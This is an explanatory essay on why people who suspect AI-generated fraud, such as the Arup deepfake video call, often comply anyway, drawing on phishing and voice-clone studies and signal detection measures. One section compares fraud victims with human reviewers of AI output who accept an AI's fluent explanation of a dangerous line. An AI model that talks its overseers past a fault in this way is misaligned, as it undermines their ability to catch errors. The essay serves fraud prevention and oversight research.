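# Why human suspicion of AI-generated content often fails to change behavior

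## From noticing something odd to refusing a request

Generative AI can produce text, voices and video that seem to come from real people, and criminals use it to obtain money and information. The standard advice to the public is to be suspicious, which protects people only if they act on their suspicion, for example by refusing a request or phoning someone who would know. People who suspect a fraud sometimes go along with it anyway. In January 2024, a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, correctly suspected that a message was fraudulent but later sent the fraudsters about US$25.6 million.

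### The Arup fraud

In the middle of the month, the employee received an email that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom and mentioned a secret transaction. According to the police account in Magramo's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim*, the secrecy made the employee think the email was a fraud. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

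Nobody else on the call was real. Hong Kong's Secretary for Security explained in *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, that the fraudsters had made the whole meeting beforehand from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice. The worker therefore never interacted with the figures on his screen. After giving their instruction, the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment orders by instant message. The Standard reported that the false chief financial officer spent most of the call issuing instructions and left in a hurry. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector, told the public that subordinates generally do not interrupt their superiors, which may be why a recording could pass for a meeting. The public broadcaster RTHK (2024) reported that the worker learned the truth only when he spoke to head office. By the time police heard of the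 fraud on 29 January, the money was gone.

The report of the worker's early doubt needs care because it comes from a police summary of what he told them after the loss, and people who have lost money have some reason to remember having been wary. The government's reply to legislators does not mention the doubt. Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, classes the worker's decision as a same-day one and argues that interrupting the call to verify identities would have looked unprofessional. But the police accounts spread the payments over a week, so the worker had many chances to phone London while away from the screen. Awkwardness during one call cannot explain why he didn't. More likely, he no longer saw anything that needed checking.

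### What the terms mean

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025), and said the criminals had compromised none of the firm's systems. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something harmful. It is called phishing when done by written message and vishing when done by voice call. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. After the fraud, Greig tried to make a deepfake of himself with free software and had an unconvincing result in about 45 minutes.

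The Arup fraud combined phishing with a deepfake video meeting, but scammers can cause large losses without one. *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) reported that a chief executive transferred $36.3 million for a fake acquisition after scammers posed as the company's chairman on WhatsApp.

Four more terms describe the victim's response. Suspicion is a person's belief, short of certainty, that something about a message, person or output is not what it claims to be. Detection is narrower and means correctly classifying an item as fake, fraudulent or faulty. A person can be suspicious of a genuine email, or of a fake one without ever concluding that it is fake. Compliance is doing what a request asks, such as paying, disclosing, clicking or approving. Protective action is refusing, pausing, checking or reporting instead. The Arup worker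 was suspicious when he read the message but complied 15 times afterwards. His call to head office was protective action, but it came too late to save the money.

### Five steps

Getting from an odd detail to a refusal takes five steps: noticing an anomaly, reading it as a sign of deception, holding that suspicion, checking it, and refusing or reporting the request. A failure at any step tends to look the same from outside, because the person does what the fraudster wanted. For example, a $36.3 million loss on a bank statement could result from a failure at any of the five.

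Sometimes there is little to notice. One participant in *International Students and Scams* (2025) clicked a scammer's link about an unpaid road toll because the student had a toll to pay. The match was a coincidence, but scammers who send enough messages will regularly get such matches. Advising people to act on their doubts doesn't help in these cases, because they have no doubts to act on.

People can also notice something odd without suspecting a fake. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) describes an experiment in which 14 computer science students each joined a Zoom interview with two researchers, cameras off. One researcher spoke normally. The other used synthetic speech, generated from less than five minutes of recordings of their own voice, to ask the student to answer a question, open a website and give a student ID number. All 14 complied with every request without visible hesitation. The speech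 was of fairly low quality, and in ten of the interviews the real interviewer had explained in advance that the colleague was unwell. Seven participants later said this excuse had settled any concern. One, who found it "really kind of worrying" how ill the interviewer sounded, had plainly heard the anomaly but took it for a symptom. Others, who were not given the excuse, assumed the interviewer had a cold or a bad microphone.

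The Arup worker noticed the secrecy and correctly found it suspicious, but he dropped his suspicion once he saw familiar faces on a video call. The request was still secret and still came from outside the usual routine, but the call seemed to answer his only question, whether the chief financial officer was really behind it.

In effect he treated the call as a check, but the fraudsters had arranged it. An independent check uses a channel the requester does not control, such as calling back on a known number. Another student in *International Students and Scams* thought a request texted by a supposed academic advisor was "highly irregular" and messaged the real advisor to make sure. People fail at this step either by skipping the check or by using a channel the requester controls. Official advice does not always distinguish between the two kinds of channel. The Hong Kong government recommends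 verifying by telephone when a relative or friend asks for money in a video or recording, but it also suggests asking a person on a video call to turn their head, or testing them with the content of the conversation. Asking for a head turn would have exposed the Arup recording, which could not respond. Whether it exposes software that alters a face or voice live depends on how good the software is, but the reliability of a call to a number from the company directory does not depend on that.

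Refusing or reporting is the last step, and it does not always wait for a check. In 2020 the security firm Nisos' *The Rise of Synthetic Audio Deepfakes* (2020) described a technology company employee who received a voicemail in what purported to be the chief executive's voice, asking for a call back to "finalize an urgent business deal". The employee found it suspicious at once, did not ring the number and passed the message to the legal department. The attack failed there. (An executive at Ferrari had a comparable success in 2024, by asking a caller who sounded like the chief executive something only the real one would know.)

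Failure at this step means complying while still suspicious. The Zoom experiment produced one apparent case, a participant who kept quiet but said afterwards that "it was very obviously a fake voice." But this participant had been in other deception studies and kept quiet for that reason. Someone who thinks a fake voice is part of an experiment has little to fear from it, so this case is poor evidence of how people behave when they believe they are talking to a criminal.

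Protective action can still greatly reduce losses after a first payment. In March 2025 a victim in Singapore transferred more than US$499,000 after a Zoom call with a deepfake of his company's chief executive, according to the Singapore Police Force (2025). When the scammers asked for another US$1.4 million the next day, he realised he was being scammed and alerted the bank, and the police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money. The Arup worker made fourteen more payments after the first.

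### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of AI fraud tend to conflate three claims about why people fall for it. Testing each claim requires a different experiment, and a remedy that would work if one claim were true may not help if another is.

| Claim | What would show it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell | People sort fake items from real ones poorly | Technical detection, proof of origin, or procedures that do not rely on anyone's eyes or ears |
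| People can tell but are influenced anyway | People who know an item is fake still judge differently from people who never saw it | Keeping the item away from whoever makes the decision |
| People doubt but comply | People who were suspicious at the time did as the request asked | Making it easy and safe to act on a doubt, or making an independent check compulsory |

To test whether people can tell AI voices from human ones, researchers typically play listeners a mix of real and synthetic clips. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues gave 22 people 16 short openings of scam calls, half spoken by humans and half by AI voices. Mean accuracy was 37.5%, worse than guessing. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The sample is too small for the exact figure to mean much, but the result doesn't suggest that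 listeners could tell the difference. In a larger test by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, with 529 participants, fake speech fooled people about 27% of the time, according to Nautilus' *Is That Really Your Boss on the Phone?* (2023).

Neither result establishes how many people a scam would catch. Every clip that Bhatti and colleagues played was a scam script, whoever was speaking. A listener could take a synthetic voice for a human one, fail the test, and still hang up on a stranger announcing a lottery prize. The reverse is possible too, since plenty of honest calls now use synthetic voices and a listener who recognises one has not thereby found a fraud. (Accuracy also mixes a listener's skill with a general readiness to answer "fake", which measures from signal detection theory can separate.)

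If people can tell that content is fake but are influenced by it anyway, a detection test will not show that influence. Psychologists use the term continued influence effect when information keeps affecting a person's judgment after the person accepts that it is false. Suppose a manager watches a video of an employee insulting a customer, learns and believes that it is a deepfake, and still rates the employee lower at the next review. The manager would get full marks on a detection test, so to find the effect, an experimenter has to compare such people with others who never saw the video. Teaching the manager to spot deepfakes would not help, because the manager already knows that this one is fake.

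The claim that people doubt but comply is the hardest to establish. Bhatti and colleagues write that, in earlier work on telephone scams, people often complied "despite expressing suspicion". A large field test, *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (2019), supports that claim less than one might expect. Researchers placed recorded scam calls to 3,000 people at Arizona State University, posing as either the tax authority or the university's human resources department. The recording asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number, and 148 people entered at least one digit. The recording then revealed that the call was a study and asked whether the scam had been convincing, and 37 people said it had not.

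The data cannot show whether the 37 people who reported doubts, a quarter of those who entered digits, complied despite their doubts or saw through the call and played along. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not record which digits people pressed, and a few people said in their recorded answers that they had not entered their real number. Entering false digits is closer to protective action than to compliance. The question also came after the debriefing, when it is easy to say that one was never fooled. The researchers subtracted the 37 from their estimate of victims, leaving 111 people "possibly tricked".

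The claim depends on the action rate given suspicion, which is the share of people suspicious at the time who take protective action. Some evidence suggests that this rate can be high. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) compared several kinds of social engineering and found that vishing succeeded only 6.6% of the time, while phishing emails succeeded 48.3% of the time. Participants who said no to vishing most often gave scepticism or distrust as their reason. Distrust evidently does stop people, at least when they are responding to test material and can refuse without consequences. But only those who refused gave reasons for refusing, so calculating the action rate would also require knowing how many of the people who said yes had felt the same distrust.

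The Arup case is a weaker example of people complying despite their doubts than its reputation suggests. Ashraf describes it as a failure of decision-making, not awareness, and argues that defences should focus on the victim's decision because people are bad at spotting fakes. The recommendation is sound, but the description seems to me only half right. According to the police, the worker was suspicious when he read the message, but a video call he didn't recognise as fake removed his doubts before he paid. A rule requiring a call to London before any secret transfer would have protected him, whereas encouragement to speak up about his doubts might not have, unless it had reached him before the video call.

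### Why this matters for AI oversight

Many safeguards for AI systems rely on a person to make the final check. For example, a programmer approves an AI agent's commands before they run, or an official signs off on a decision that software has recommended. These safeguards work only if a person who sees something wrong will stop it, which designers often take for granted. Here, effective oversight means review that finds and stops the faults it is meant to stop, not just review that is active or feels careful.

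A code reviewer can fail at the same points as a fraud victim. The reviewer may miss a dangerous line altogether, or see it and attribute it to an unfamiliar style. A reviewer who does become suspicious may ask the AI system that wrote the line, receive a fluent explanation and approve it, much as a fraud victim might check a request by contacting the person who sent it. A reviewer who remains unconvinced may still approve the line because a deadline is close and nobody has said who is allowed to halt the work. A better display of the code might help reviewers notice the line, but it would not help one who has seen the fault and lacks the authority to stop it.

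The comparison has limits. A reviewer's job is to look for faults, whereas the Arup worker's was to make payments. Most AI errors involve no impostor and no attempt to hurry anyone. A reviewer may also approve hundreds of sound outputs before meeting a bad one, which could wear down attention in a way that a single extraordinary request does not. Experiments on fraud can suggest where a reviewer's doubt might fail to lead to action, but measuring how often this happens requires studies of people reviewing AI systems.

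## How the gap between suspicion and action is measured

To stop a deception, a person has to notice something odd, suspect deception and act on the suspicion. Each step depends on the one before it, so the chance of completing all three is a product:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(suspect | notice) × P(act | suspect)

The vertical bar means "given", and the last term is the action rate given suspicion. The five steps described earlier fit into these three terms if "suspect" means still being suspicious when deciding, and "act" covers both checking and refusing. Under these definitions, the Arup worker's failure belongs to the second term, because the video call had removed his doubts before he paid.

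In a hypothetical example, 70% of people notice something odd about a fraudulent request, 60% of those become suspicious, and half of the suspicious people act. Then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so about one person in five stops the fraud. Raising the share who notice by 20 percentage points, to 90%, increases the result to 0.27. Raising the share who act by the same amount, to 70%, increases it to 0.294, because adding the same amount to a smaller factor increases the product more. The example doesn't show which improvement would be easier to achieve.

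The overall rate does not show which term is low. In another group, 30% might notice, 70% of those suspect, and every suspicious person act, which also gives 0.21. Encouraging this group to act on its suspicions would not help, because everyone who is suspicious already acts. A company that only counts how many employees fall for its test emails cannot tell which of these problems it has.

The terms can also affect one another. A warning might raise suspicion from 0.6 to 0.9 by creating many mild doubts, which people may be less inclined to act on. If the action rate then fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the overall rate would rise to 0.252 instead of the 0.315 expected from changing the second term alone. And the formula leaves out people who stop a fraud without suspecting anything, for example because their employer requires a phone call before every large payment.

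### Separating skill from caution

Someone who calls every message fake will catch every fake, but has no skill at telling them apart. Signal detection theory separates skill from caution by using two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of fake items that a person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that the person calls fake. Two measures follow:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

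c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In this model, each message leaves an impression of how fake it seems, and the person answers "fake" when that impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression from fake items and the average from genuine ones. It is zero for a person who is guessing. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the person leans neither way and positive when the person needs more evidence before answering "fake".

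The same measures work for refusing. Count a refused fake as a hit and a refused genuine request as a false alarm, and a person has one d′ and c for judging and another pair for acting. In this invented example, the person separates fake from genuine equally well throughout:

| Task | Fakes caught (H) | Genuine items rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "fake" | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
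| Refusing, if refusal takes more evidence | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusing, if refusal takes less evidence | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Someone who needs more evidence to refuse a request than to call it fake would call 69 of 100 fake requests fake but refuse only 50. If both decisions rest on the same impression, this person would comply with 19 requests that they would call fake if asked. The most direct remedy is to lower the evidence needed to refuse. If the person needed only as much evidence to refuse a request as to call it fake, they would refuse 69% of fake requests, but their refusals of genuine requests would also rise from 16% to 31%.

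In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) compared the benefits and costs of ways to reduce phishing risk. They concluded that reducing response bias, a tendency to favor one answer, brings more net benefit than improving sensitivity.

Both measures require genuine items as well as fake ones. Many field experiments send people only fraudulent messages, so they yield a hit rate but no false-alarm rate. If 80% of employees ignore a test email, they may be good at spotting phishing, or they may ignore most of their email.

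### An experiment that found more caution in action

The table's last row is closer to what happened in the best-known experiment on phishing judgments and behavior. In *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016) used signal detection theory to compare two tasks, deciding whether an email is phishing and deciding what to do with it. In one experiment they varied the order of the tasks and whether participants knew how common phishing was among the emails, and in a second they varied which task people performed.

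*Better Beware* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2019) describes the first experiment, which had 152 participants from an online crowdsourcing platform. After seeing a cartoon on how to detect phishing, participants handled email for a fictional office worker, Kelly Harmon of the Soma Corporation. For each email, they answered "Is this a phishing e-mail?" and chose what to do from a list that included clicking the link, replying, archiving, deleting and reporting as spam. They also rated their confidence and how bad the consequences would be of falling for the email if it was phishing.

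In the study announced in Carnegie Mellon University's *Gone phishin'* (2016), participants identified just over half of the phishing emails but left roughly three-quarters of the phishing links unclicked. They therefore acted more cautiously than they classified, whereas the opposite pattern would be likely if people commonly recognised a fraud and went along with it. At least about a fifth of the phishing emails must have gone unclicked even though the participant had not called them phishing. Casey Canfield, the lead author, said that some users caught most of the phishing only because they were "biased to think everything was a phishing attack".

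These averages do not give the action rate given suspicion, because they do not show how often, if ever, participants called an email phishing and clicked anyway. People clicked about a quarter of the phishing links and identified about half of the phishing emails. The share of identified emails they held back from could therefore range from about half, if every click followed a correct identification, to all, if none did.

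An unclicked link isn't always a sign of caution, either. A participant who archived an email may have found it boring, and one who replied to it had not protected Kelly Harmon. The incentives also favoured not clicking. Participants who called a genuine email phishing were marked wrong, but they lost nothing by leaving its link unclicked, because Kelly Harmon's work was imaginary. In a real job, an employee who ignores a manager's request may have to explain why.

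Canfield and colleagues report that performance differed between evaluating emails and responding to them, but not when the task varied in other ways, so the difference was not just a product of asking one person both questions in a row. They also found that people who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, while more confident people were more willing. How cautiously people act therefore seems to depend partly on what they think is at stake, and an experiment with trivial stakes could miss the behavior it is meant to measure.

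### The telephone experiment at Arizona State University

The scam calls described in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* avoided some of these problems because university staff received them on their real work phones and did not know about the study. But 37 people entered digits and later said that the scam had not convinced them, and their responses are hard to interpret.

The recording first announced a problem or a reward, such as a tax lawsuit or a performance bonus, and told the listener to press 1. It then asked for digits, which 148 of the 256 people who pressed 1 entered. Only 72 of those 148 answered the survey question after the debriefing. Of these, 35 said that the scam had convinced them, and the other 37 did not.

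The wording of the question is part of the difficulty. The recorded question was whether the scam "was able to convince you to enter your Social Security number", so anyone who had entered made-up digits could truthfully answer no. It also did not cover what people had believed when they pressed the keys.

Their explanations raise further doubts. The most common reason for being unconvinced was that the tax authority or the university would not make such a call. Two people said they would never enter a Social Security number on an incoming call, although both had pressed at least one key when the recording asked for theirs. They may have entered false digits or adopted the rule after learning about the study. Two others objected that a real payroll call would have asked for the whole number, and the researchers suspected the two might have supplied it.

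People who had believed the scam also had reason to keep quiet. Of the 37 who said they were unconvinced, 27 left a recorded comment, compared with 17 of the 35 who said they were convinced. None of the recordings from people convinced by the tax calls contained a usable explanation. The researchers thought that participants were less willing to explain why they had believed the call after hearing that they had fallen for a scam. Embarrassment could also have led some people to say they were unconvinced. Another 76 people who entered digits did not say whether they were convinced.

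The counts are compatible with almost any rate of action among suspicious people. Between pressing 1 and entering digits, 108 people dropped out. If they all left out of suspicion, and the 37 were the only others with doubts and gave real digits, then 108 of 145 suspicious people protected themselves, or 74%. If only 20 of the 108 left out of suspicion and the rest were busy, the rate falls to 20 of 57, or 35%. If all 37 entered false digits, it rises to 100%. These calculations also leave out people who hung up during the first message, because the published counts do not separate them from the many calls that reached voicemail.

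The experiment is better evidence that a recorded call can get people to enter digits, and that the caller's story affects how many do. When the call appeared to come from a payroll office listed in the university's directory, 35 of 300 people entered something, compared with 2 of 300 when it offered an unclaimed tax refund.

### Recording a doubt before hindsight changes it

Once people know that a message was fake, they may remember doubting it even if they did not. This could have affected the survey in *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018). Researchers sent phishing emails containing deliberate errors to students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, then sent all of them a debriefing statement before surveying those who had opened an email. Such a survey also misses students whose suspicion kept them from opening the email, and leaving them out would make suspicion look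 less effective than it was.

Researchers can measure suspicion more accurately if they ask about trust before revealing what the study is about. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, had 115 university students and staff work through a simulated inbox for 15 minutes without telling them that it contained four phishing emails. Participants then rated how trustworthy several of the emails seemed. After that, the researchers revealed the purpose of the study and asked participants to circle anything suspicious they had noticed. The ratings are better evidence of what people thought during the task, because a participant who knows that an email is phishing can easily find something to circle. But the ratings also came after the decision, and someone who has just typed a password into a site may prefer to believe that the site was safe.

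Researchers can also ask people about their suspicions during the deception. In *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), participants watched a simulated scam call and judged at each stage whether what the caller said was part of a scam. Their answers show how suspicion rises or falls during the call without relying on memory. But asking whether a call is a scam suggests that it might be one, and people watching a video have no chance to hand over money. To check for the first problem, researchers could question only a random half of the participants. If both halves complied equally often, the questions probably had little effect on what people did.

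Some studies infer doubt from action, which makes the action rate impossible to calculate. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) invented a government agency and contacted 644 older Americans, whose average age was almost 86, about supposed suspicious activity on their accounts. Of the 203 who answered a call or phoned in, they classed 97 as sceptical and 106 as "conversions". Refusing to cooperate or to give information counted as scepticism, and giving the last four digits of a Social Security number counted as conversion, so someone who questioned the caller closely and then gave the digits would have been a conversion. Everyone in the sceptical group protected themselves by definition, so the apparent action rate of 100% results from how the categories were defined. The study does measure how many people were vulnerable,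 which was its purpose. Close to 5% of the participants gave the digits.

### What counts as going along

Researchers may misread an action even when they record it directly. People sometimes click a link to find out whether a site is genuine, so *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a phishing study inside a company, counted a test as failed only if the employee entered login details. The study did not store what people typed, so it could not distinguish a real password from an invented one. Protecting participants often leaves this kind of uncertainty, because the data that would show whether they really complied is the same data a criminal would want.

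In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), researchers made unexpected scam calls to legally blind and sighted people and recorded whether they pressed 1, an earlier and safer action than entering Social Security digits. They did not ask for the digits, partly because doing so might harm blind participants who receive Social Security benefits. The original scams ask people to press 1, but pressing it does not show that a person would go on to surrender anything. At Arizona State, 42% of those who pressed 1 entered no digits afterwards.

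Surveys avoid the ethical problem by asking people what they would do, but respondents risk neither losing money nor offending anyone. The direction of the error is hard to predict. Someone who says they would refuse might give in to an angry manager on the phone, and someone who agrees to a payment in a survey might never make it. Results also depend on how answers are categorized. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall compliance rate of 16.5%, which includes people who only might comply. Suppose that 6 people in 100 answer "yes" to a scam request and 10 answer "unsure". The compliance rate is 16% if the unsure count as yes and 6% if they count as no. Either choice makes suspicion harder to study, because the unsure are the people whose doubts one would most like to follow.

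### Knowing about the test

People who know a study is about phishing look for phishing. As an attention check, Canfield's study included an email that instructed participants to answer that it was not phishing. Many found the instruction suspicious and answered that it was phishing, so the researchers dropped the check.

A realistic setting can reduce this effect but cannot remove it if the task mentions fraud. In *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026), participants judged ten emails in an imitation of a popular email program, and an introductory page told them that legitimate and malicious messages would arrive at random. The researchers meant both features to keep participants from becoming unusually suspicious. But participants still had to decide whether each email was fraudulent, which few people do with every email at work.

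When Zhuo and colleagues kept the subject of phishing hidden, only one of their 115 participants avoided all four phishing emails. On average, participants fell for 2.7 of them by submitting login details or opening an attachment. They did far worse than the participants in Canfield's experiment, but the secrecy may explain only part of the difference. The researchers also tailored the emails to participants' assigned work and made them more deceptive than those in an earlier study, in which most people were not fooled.

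Researchers also don't know how well test scores predict what happens on people's own computers. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) gave the detection task to people who had already agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. These participants detected phishing about as well as the earlier online sample, but their scores were unrelated to whether malicious software, files or web addresses appeared in the monitoring data. With 98 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, and malicious files can arrive by routes other than email. *Better Beware* later found that people whose confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were less likely to have malicious files on their computers. Knowing when one's judgment is unreliable may matter more than its average accuracy, but a single correlation is weak evidence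 for this.

### When ignoring a doubt is reasonable

So far, complying with a doubtful request has counted as a failure. But checking takes time, and some doubts are not worth the trouble. Suppose a check costs C and would avert a loss L if the request is fraudulent, and let p be the probability that it is. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. Checking therefore pays when p × L is greater than C, or

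p > C / L

Suppose a colleague's message asks for $15 towards a leaving present, and tracking the colleague down would take time worth $6. The threshold for checking is 6/15, or 40%. Someone who puts the chance of fraud at 20% can reasonably pay without checking, since the expected loss is only $3. But more than the requested amount may be at risk. If the payment link could also expose a bank account holding $3,000, the threshold drops to about 0.2%, and a 20% chance of fraud justifies checking.

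At the other extreme, a phone call to London that took $50 of staff time could have protected Arup from losing US$25.6 million. The threshold for making that call is about a one in 500,000 chance of fraud, so even a worker with no suspicion should make it unless fraud is rarer than that among similar requests. The fraud rate and the number of false alarms matter more when a rule applies to thousands of requests. The threshold also assumes that the call would expose any fraud. If it would expose only half of all frauds, the threshold doubles.

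Checking a suspicious request is usually better than refusing it outright, because refusing also blocks genuine requests. Suppose a fraudulent request puts $10,000 at risk, refusing a genuine one costs $1,000 by delaying an order, and a reliable check costs $20. If p is the probability of fraud, complying has an expected cost of p × $10,000 and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $1,000. Complying costs least only when p is below 0.2%, and refusing only when p is above 98%. Between those thresholds checking costs least, so someone who considers only obeying or refusing usually misses the best option.

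The same reasoning makes it harder to interpret experiments in which participants comply despite being suspicious. A participant who risks no money has an L close to zero, so even a strong suspicion gives them little reason to spend time checking. Their compliance would then be weak evidence of what they would do with their savings at stake.

The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an employee expects to lose the equivalent of $500 in goodwill if she questions a genuine order from the chief financial officer, and a $5,000 bonus if she follows a fraudulent one that loses the firm $1 million. Her threshold is 500/5,000, or 10%. The firm's is 500/1,000,000, or 0.05%, even if it counts her lost goodwill in full. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that an order is fraudulent, she can sensibly ignore her suspicion, even though her employer would very much want her to check.

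## How well people can tell AI-generated content from real

Doubt about a voice or video is a reason to act only if people doubt fakes more often than real items. For example, if people doubted 60% of fake voices and 30% of real ones, a doubt would double the odds that a voice is fake. If they doubted 60% of both, a doubt would leave the odds unchanged, and someone who ignored it would lose no information.

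### Voices

People now call good voice clones, which imitate a particular person, AI-generated only slightly more often than they do real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) asked 50 people in the UK to sort 80 recordings. Half were of real speakers, and half were clones that commercial software had made from about four minutes of each speaker's voice. Listeners called 42% of the clones and 38% of the real voices AI-generated. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

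Another 50 listeners heard the same real recordings mixed with generic AI voices, which do not copy anyone. They called 59% of the AI voices and 19% of the real ones AI-generated, for a d′ of 1.30. Listeners doubted the real recordings twice as often in the other experiment, where the fakes were more convincing. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from every recording and regenerated clones with obvious faults. A fraudster can also discard bad clones, but cleaning up the real voices may have made the task harder than it would be on the phone.

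Listeners did somewhat better in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024), where 300 people correctly identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices. Accuracy varies widely between experiments. According to the review in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), many studies have found accuracy between 60% and 80%, but it was only 42% among university students in one study and 16% in another that spliced real and fake speech together.

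The 37.5% accuracy that Bhatti and colleagues measured with scam calls is therefore unusually low, partly because they counted "uncertain" answers as wrong. Someone who answered "uncertain" for four of the 16 clips and guessed on the other 12 would average six correct answers, or 37.5%. The d′ of about zero is more informative, because it shows that the listeners' answers did not separate AI speech from human speech.

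Even that result comes from a test with 22 listeners, two AI voices and two human voices. All four voices sounded like American men. The AI voices were generic, the kind that Lavan's listeners could often pick out, and the clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds. A longer call would give a listener more speech to judge and a chance to ask questions, but it would also give the caller more time to apply pressure.

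A voice clone used for impersonation has to sound like a particular person as well as sound human. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker. Listeners answered "different" 41% of the time when one recording was a clone of the speaker in the other, and 31% of the time when the two were separate real recordings of one person. People's voices vary from one occasion to the next, so a voice sounding unlike the person is weak evidence of a clone. The speakers were public figures, but in 78% of judgments the listener could not correctly name the first speaker. In a similar test by Barrington and colleagues, the median listener accepted a clone as the real speaker 83% of the time.

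### Images and video

*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies of still images, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier meta-analysis of 56 papers on several media found that people were about 55% accurate, and Bhatti and colleagues cite it as evidence that people perform inconsistently. Stockner and colleagues also found large differences between studies, so neither average is a good predictor of how well people will judge a given fake.

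Recent experiments with video have produced slightly higher figures. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, with a d′ of 0.66 and no overall bias toward answering "real" or "AI-generated". In Sarfraz, Karim and Kim's *Synthetic Realities* (2025), 87 participants averaged 60% accuracy, but Xue and colleagues note that accuracy in that study fell to 43% for videos generated from text alone.

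The largest set of judgments comes from *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Reviewers recognised 60.3% of AI-generated videos and wrongly called 22.8% of real ones generated. They caught 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed commercial ones. However, about nine in ten of the videos they saw were AI-generated. A reviewer who realised this would have had good reason to answer "generated" more readily than someone scrolling through the news.

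Fakes are usually much rarer outside experiments, so a viewer's doubt is much less likely to be correct. The base rate here is the share of items that are fake. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 videos are fake, a base rate of 1%. Viewers as good as the crisis-video reviewers would doubt 60 of the fakes but also about 2,260 of the 9,900 real videos, so only 2.6% of their doubts would be correct. The table repeats this calculation for other results, using the same base rate.

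| What people judged | Fakes doubted | Real items doubted | Chance that a doubted item is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 42% | 38% | 1.1% |
| Everyday videos (Xue and colleagues) | 62% | 37% | 1.7% |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 61% | 33% | 1.8% |
| Crisis videos (*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*) | 60% | 23% | 2.6% |
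| Generic AI voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 59% | 19% | 3.0% |

With a base rate of 10%, the figure for crisis videos rises to 23%. Someone with a separate reason to expect a fake, such as an unusual request, can therefore put more weight on an odd-looking face.

### Confidence

People who do not know how unreliable their judgment is may see no need to check it. Among Bhatti and colleagues' listeners, 47% were "very confident" in at least five of their 16 answers. Of the 22 listeners, 16 thought an AI-generated call about bank fraud was from a human, and "very confident" was the most common rating for that clip. The 41% who had taken some cybersecurity training did little better, misclassifying an average of 9.6 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

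The results were less discouraging in the larger video experiment, by Xue and colleagues. Before starting, participants expected to classify 61.9% of the videos correctly, and they achieved almost exactly that. But they overestimated how they ranked against other people by about 13 percentile points. The least accurate quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the most accurate quarter expected 64% and got 82%.

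Those gaps probably exaggerate how badly individuals misjudge themselves. Each person judged only 18 videos, so luck alone would give equally skilled people scores with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 13.7 points, so much of the difference between the bottom and top quarters was chance, which nobody could have predicted.

Overconfident participants were more willing to share videos they believed were human-made and less willing to share those they believed were AI-generated. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that confident people act more readily on their judgments, right or wrong. Reducing confidence might make people check more often, but it might also make them drop a correct suspicion.

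### Why familiar signs of a fake stop working

A sign helps to identify fakes only while it is more common in fakes than in real items. Pauses, filler words and audible breaths used to suggest a human speaker because speech software left them out. Bhatti and colleagues wrote the same "uh" and "um" into the scripts for both the AI voices and the human speakers, so the filler words could not help listeners tell them apart, but listeners relied on them anyway. One explained that "you can hear the person pausing", and another thought an AI clip was "too genuine" to be AI.

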